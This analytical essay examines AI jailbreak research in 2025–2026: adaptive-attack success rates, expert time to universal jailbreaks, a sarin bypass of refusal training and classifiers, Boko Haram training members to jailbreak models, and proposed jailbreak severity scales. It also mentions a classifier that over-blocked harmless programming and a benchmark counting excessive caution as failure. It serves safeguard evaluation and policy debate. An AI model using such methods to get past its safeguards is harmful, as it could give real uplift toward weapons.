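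Franco's study has an advantage over FAR.AI's because it included adaptive attacks, which accounted for most of its successes. Fixed attacks that only disguised the request worked less than 0.2% of the time. If FAR.AI had let its attacks adapt, it might have found universal jailbreaks for the two stronger models as well.

The percentages are less certain than they look, because AI models decided what counted as harmful. Franco originally used three judges, but one of them confirmed 99% to 100% of the answers it saw, so it hardly acted as a check. The revised study uses five and requires four to agree. The judges still differ widely. GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5% of the suspected successes, while Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed only 20.0%. If all five had to agree, Fable 5's rate would fall from 2.72% to 0.82%. No human has checked the answers on a large scale.

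Part of Fable 5's good score also came from empty replies, which it returned to about 44% of the attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. When Franco counted only attempts that got a reply, the strongest type of attack succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8. An empty reply withholds dangerous information, but we can't learn much from it about how the model would behave if an attacker got it to respond.

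In the study, Fable 5.1 produced harmful answers in 8.19% of attempts, three times as often as Fable 5. The newer model did better on child safety under the strongest attack and much worse on several other subjects. Franco used a different and possibly stronger attacking model for Fable 5.1, and trusts the direction of the change more than its size. FAR.AI's result for Fable 5 may not apply to Fable 5.1.

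### Counting hours instead of dollars

UK AISI reports how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak, which is easier to compare with the 2025 results than FAR.AI's dollar costs. According to OpenAI, UK AISI's experts tested GPT-5.5 before its April 2026 release and developed a universal jailbreak for cyber attacks in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acts through several steps.

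Cyber safeguards may have caught up with biological ones, since the six hours is closer to the time Davies gave for biology in 2025 (about five hours) than to the time for other subjects (ten minutes). The comparison doesn't prove it, because Davies's ten minutes covered a mixture of subjects. The six hours also can't be used to judge GPT-5.5's biological safeguards, which OpenAI built earlier.

Gleave estimated on The Cognitive Revolution that a determined expert would need weeks to break Anthropic's or OpenAI's systems in 2026. If he meant the same kind of work as FAR.AI's 40-hour biological bypass of Claude Opus 4, it now takes several times longer than it did about a year earlier. Both figures are rough, so the increase is more believable than any exact ratio.

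It is also hard for outsiders to confirm a repair. OpenAI changed the safeguards several times after learning of UK AISI's six-hour attack, but UK AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration error. Nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed its repairs to ChatGPT agent before that release either.

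## Is it fair to judge a safeguard by its developer's own definition of failure?

A developer's own definition of failure is the right standard for judging whether it told the truth about a safeguard. It is a poorer guide to whether the safeguard makes anyone safer, because a company can keep a promise that was too weak to reduce the risk.

### Three guarantees for one lock

Suppose a lock-maker's old lock took five minutes to pick. The maker brings out a new one with three guarantees:

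1. Nobody can pick it.
2. A publicly known way of picking it will exist on no more than six days in any month.
3. Picking it takes much longer than picking the old one.

A customer picks the new lock after 40 hours and privately tells the maker, who changes the design. The first guarantee was false, because it covered every case and this is a counterexample. The second still holds, because the customer never published the method. The third looks fairly good, because 40 hours is 480 times five minutes.

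Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offered the first guarantee. Anthropic offered versions of the other two. OpenAI made similar claims without the numbers, saying that universal jailbreaks would be challenging to find and that it would fix public ones quickly.

Davies reported that UK AISI had jailbroken every model it had tried, which would refute the first guarantee for all of them. But his team jailbroke one model in about ten minutes with a public attack the team already knew, and needed more than seven hours for a model released six months later. Those times support the third guarantee.

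The weaker guarantees can also be refuted, but doing so takes more evidence. At the upper end of Anthropic's forecast, there would be a public jailbreak on one day in five, so someone who checked on a single day would have a 20% chance of finding one. If the forecast were right, the chance of finding one on each of three days chosen months apart would be at most 0.8%. Finding one on three consecutive days would be much weaker evidence, because a single unrepaired jailbreak could account for all three.

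A claim that a task is difficult can fail in a different way, when someone who succeeds quickly publishes a method that others can copy. The first success might have been luck, but the method makes the task quick for everyone.

### Does a serious attacker need a universal jailbreak?

In February 2026 Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity, called the company's resistance to jailbreaks "a partial success story" for its Responsible Scaling Policy. He credited the policy with getting many busy teams to cooperate on the safeguards, though he was unsure whether the goal had been worth the effort.

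Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed. He estimated that jailbreaking basically any model takes about ten hours, which he considered a tiny part of the work of building a biological weapon. He thought it at least 75% likely that jailbreaking would remain no more than a moderate obstacle.

Habryka accepted that nobody had published an easy-to-develop universal jailbreak. But he considered query-specific jailbreaks the relevant comparison, because it seemed to him that anyone who tried moderately hard could get one. He also allowed that Anthropic had perhaps met its ASL-3 commitments, so his objection was mainly to the commitments themselves. He admitted he had spent only about five hours thinking about the subject.

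Whether ten hours is a small obstacle depends on how many times the attacker has to spend them. Anthropic expected an attacker to need answers to dozens of questions. At ten hours each, 30 questions would take 300 hours, or seven and a half working weeks. Spending 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak would be faster. But if an attack on one question needs only small changes to work on the next, the total might be little more than the first ten hours. Habryka's objection is strongest for attacks like these, which are too narrow to count as universal but still save most of the work.

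The participant who corrected Habryka about FAR.AI's sarin result also guessed that similar help with dangerous pathogens would be much harder to get. FAR.AI's 40-hour biological bypass somewhat supports that guess. But the same participant made a concession that weakens Anthropic's argument more than the correction weakens Habryka's, agreeing that the focus on universal jailbreaks "isn't that well justified" if attackers develop jailbreaks for themselves.

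At least one armed group apparently teaches jailbreaking. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI told The Cognitive Revolution that Cambridge researchers had found the jihadist group Boko Haram using language models to develop and troubleshoot explosives, and training members of different cells to jailbreak the models. Explosives are much easier to make than biological weapons, so this doesn't show that such a group could make one. But Anthropic expected attackers to rely mostly on jailbreaks published by other people, and a group that teaches jailbreaking depends less on those.

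A second reply to Habryka was that finding a jailbreak takes many failed attempts, each of which may alert the developer. If every suspicious prompt carried a 1% chance of a ban, an attacker would have about a 5% chance of still having the account after 300 of them. The risk of a ban matters most for query-specific jailbreaks, because every new question brings new failures. But the calculation assumes that a ban ends the attempt, and an attacker who can buy another account cheaply may lose very little unless the developer connects the two accounts.

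Someone also asked how the attacker would recognise the right answer among several wrong ones, which is harder for a novice than for a trained biologist.

These replies make the ten-hour figure look too low for biology, at least against the safeguards of 2026. They don't show that universal jailbreaks are the main danger. Anthropic based that assumption on threat scenarios it kept secret, so neither Habryka nor his critics could settle whether it was correct.

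### If it gives up sarin, what else will it give up?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raised a different problem after reading that Anthropic was not trying to block single facts such as sarin's chemical formula. He asked how a company that can't keep a model from revealing the formula will stop the model from explaining the many steps involved in something more dangerous.

Mowshowitz offered some answers himself. A long project gives the attacker many chances to fail or get caught, particularly if each step needs its own jailbreak. The developer can look for suspicious patterns across a conversation, even when no single message stands out. A jailbreak may also leave the model able to handle simpler requests but too unreliable for difficult work. He worried that these distinctions were "not fully real", but thought the approach would probably work for now.

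The usual reply is that Anthropic made the classifiers narrow on purpose, so a classifier that lets through an answer about nerve agents may still block an answer about viruses.

That reply covers only the classifiers, and only partly. Refusal training is supposed to work for both chemical and biological weapons, and FAR.AI's sarin attack got past both that training and the classifier on users' messages. The result gave Anthropic a reason to test its biological safeguards against the same method immediately, though it didn't show that they were broken.

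### A broad promise with a narrow footnote

A third objection is that Anthropic let the public think its promise covered all CBRN weapons, while a footnote limited the classifiers to biology. But as far as anyone can establish, the footnote was there from the first day, so Anthropic did not add the limit later to excuse a jailbreak.

This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic changed its claim afterwards, but a weak one to the charge that it misled people. FAR.AI tests safeguards professionally and still missed the footnote, so it is unreasonable to expect a journalist or a customer to have found it. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by writing "biological" instead of "CBRN" in the main text. The sarin jailbreaks refuted what many readers thought Anthropic had claimed, though not its actual claim, and Anthropic bears much of the responsibility for that misunderstanding.

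A company that defines failure can also change the definition. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had relaxed its ASL-3 rules on the theft of model weights about a week before it released Claude Opus 4. The new rules no longer required protection against employees with access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic called the change minor, and it had nothing to do with jailbreaks, but Mowshowitz thought the timing alone reduced trust, because people can't rely much on a commitment that a company can loosen just before it applies.

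Habryka made the same complaint about the whole policy, arguing that a company isn't committed to anything it can revise at will. Karnofsky thought rigid commitments can tie a company to measures that turn out not to help. He has a point, because nobody in 2023 knew which safeguards would work. But if companies are free to revise their promises, outsiders should judge each jailbreak by the version in force when it happened. Otherwise, a later revision could reclassify a failure as a success.

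### Could an outsider refute the claims at all?

If hardly anyone can test a claim, the lack of a refutation is weak evidence for it. Outsiders who want to test biological safeguards face several obstacles, and the first is legal. The questions they need to ask usually break the developer's terms of use, which allow it to close their accounts or sue them.

Researchers who look for flaws in ordinary software have more protection than those who test AI. Stanford HAI, a research institute, lists established rules for reporting flaws, safeguards from the US Department of Justice, and voluntary "safe harbours", in which companies promise not to pursue people who test in good faith. It found nothing comparable for AI. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for a safe harbour, and the Federation of American Scientists has urged Congress to protect independent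 testers.

Account bans are probably a more common problem for researchers than lawsuits. A developer's monitoring can't easily distinguish a researcher from an attacker, because both send the same messages. To show that a jailbreak works on most biological questions, a tester has to ask many of them, so the accounts running the most informative tests are the most likely to be banned. If the safeguards work as OpenAI described, they would stop much of the research that could confirm that they work.

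Researchers who join a bounty get the access they need, but they must keep their findings secret unless the company agrees to publication. The people best placed to refute a company's claim that its safeguards are sufficient have therefore often agreed not to do so publicly.

In biology, testers can't safely publish a model's answers to prove that a jailbreak worked. They could show the answers privately to a biologist, but the biologist would need an unprotected model for comparison to tell whether the jailbreak was "highly effective" in Anthropic's sense.

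Because that phrase is vague, the developer can decide what counts as a failure. According to VPN Central, Anthropic rejected Pliny's claim about Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 partly because, in its view, a true jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. This is a sensible way to decide which reports are urgent, but using it as a definition means that outsiders can't show that a jailbreak exists until they have shown that it is dangerous, which they seldom have the means to do.

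### Why security firms publish petrol bombs

Asking for petrol bomb instructions avoids almost all of these difficulties. Security firms can judge the answer without hiring a specialist, and can publish a screenshot without adding much to what people already know. They need only one answer, and can get it on the day of the release, while journalists are still writing about the model. A biological test would take longer, put the firms' accounts at greater risk and produce results they mostly couldn't publish. The firms had good reasons to choose the easier subject even if they cared more about biology.

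For the same reasons, the absence of public biological jailbreaks is weak evidence that none exist. Suppose you initially think it 50% likely that outsiders could jailbreak a new model on a given subject. If a jailbreak for petrol bombs were possible, there might be a 90% chance that somebody would announce one, so hearing of none should lower your estimate to about 9%. For biology, the chance of an announcement might be only 10%, so hearing of none should lower your estimate only to about 47%. These percentages are invented, but whatever numbers you choose, silence is weak evidence if people who found a jailbreak would be unlikely to announce it.

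The lack of published jailbreaks is better evidence for the narrower claim that Anthropic made. Its forecast counted only public jailbreaks, so a careful web search that finds none directly supports the forecast as of that day. Habryka also treated this as evidence, reasoning that if universal jailbreaks were easy to develop, somebody would have published one, and anybody could then have pasted it into a prompt. This is plausible, because a person can publish an attack without publishing the dangerous answers it produced.

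The inference may weaken as safeguards improve. Gleave and his interviewer on The Cognitive Revolution discussed jailbreaks becoming more like zero-days, software flaws that are valuable because the maker does not yet know about them. A jailbreak found in ten minutes is worth little except for bragging, but someone who has spent weeks on one has more reason to sell it or keep it secret.

Even a large search can miss a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI found none for GPT-5.6 Sol in any domain, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions one that got the same model to help with cyberattacks.

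### Making independent tests possible

Some of the obstacles could be removed without new laws. *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*, a SiliconANGLE report from January 2026, describes a standard set of permissions and legal protections that organisations can offer people who test their AI systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that developers state on their websites what testing they permit, open reporting channels for a wide range of harms, and promise not to retaliate against researchers who find weaknesses.

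*Frontier AI Auditing* would also require testers to follow published rules, disclose their findings responsibly, and avoid misusing sensitive information or breaking other laws. In a dispute, they would have to show that they had complied. That seems fair, but it leaves some risk with testers, who can't be certain of protection until the dispute is over. For biology, a safe harbour would also need a private way to have answers checked, because a legal right to publish them would be no use to a responsible researcher.

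### Who else could define failure?

In June 2026 the US government briefly applied a much stricter standard than any developer's. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5.

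Anthropic objected that applying this standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments", as ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reported. The company was probably right about this, because treating any narrow jailbreak as a failure means demanding a guarantee that no jailbreak will ever work, and Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently provide one. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless programming work more often.

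Independent groups have proposed standards between these extremes. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compares 52 models on three kinds of biology prompts: those a model should refuse for everyone, those it should answer only for verified researchers, and harmless ones it should always answer. Unlike a company's sufficiency claim, this standard also counts excessive caution as a failure. It specifies which answers a model should withhold, but not how long a jailbreak should take.

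FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside its 2026 comparison, listing attacks that any leading model should withstand. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and 249 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. It is hard to call the standard unrealistic, because two companies have met it. Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini because jailbreaks differ in severity. He is right, and FAR.AI did not measure how useful the answers would be to an attacker, but that doesn't explain why Gemini failed tests that its competitors passed.

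The developers are now writing a shared standard themselves. Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks gives a jailbreak a lower score if it takes an expert to sort the good answers from the bad, and a zero for discoverability if a trusted tester keeps it confidential. After adding up the scores, assessors may raise the final rating but not lower it. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed with Anthropic that the Amazon jailbreak was minor at most, but was wary of one company trying to write the rules for the others.

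The Frontier Model Forum, whose founding members are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since proposed a similar scale. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the draft is open for comment until 21 December and the Forum advises against relying on it yet. An industry body has an interest in a lenient scale. The Forum acknowledged in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that deciding which risks are acceptable requires public discussion and a wide range of participants.

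Both scales measure what a jailbreak adds to the tools already available, so the same jailbreak scores lower as those tools improve. This is reasonable for cyberattacks, because defenders can use the better tools too, but it would be a poor rule for biology. If one company released a model that freely helped people make biological weapons, a jailbreak that got the same help from a competitor's model would add nothing and score zero, even though the danger had grown. Anthropic avoided this problem in its 2025 safeguards report by comparing its model with the tools of 2023. Neither of the new scales covers biology, so a developer whose biological safeguards fail still decides for itself how serious the failure is.
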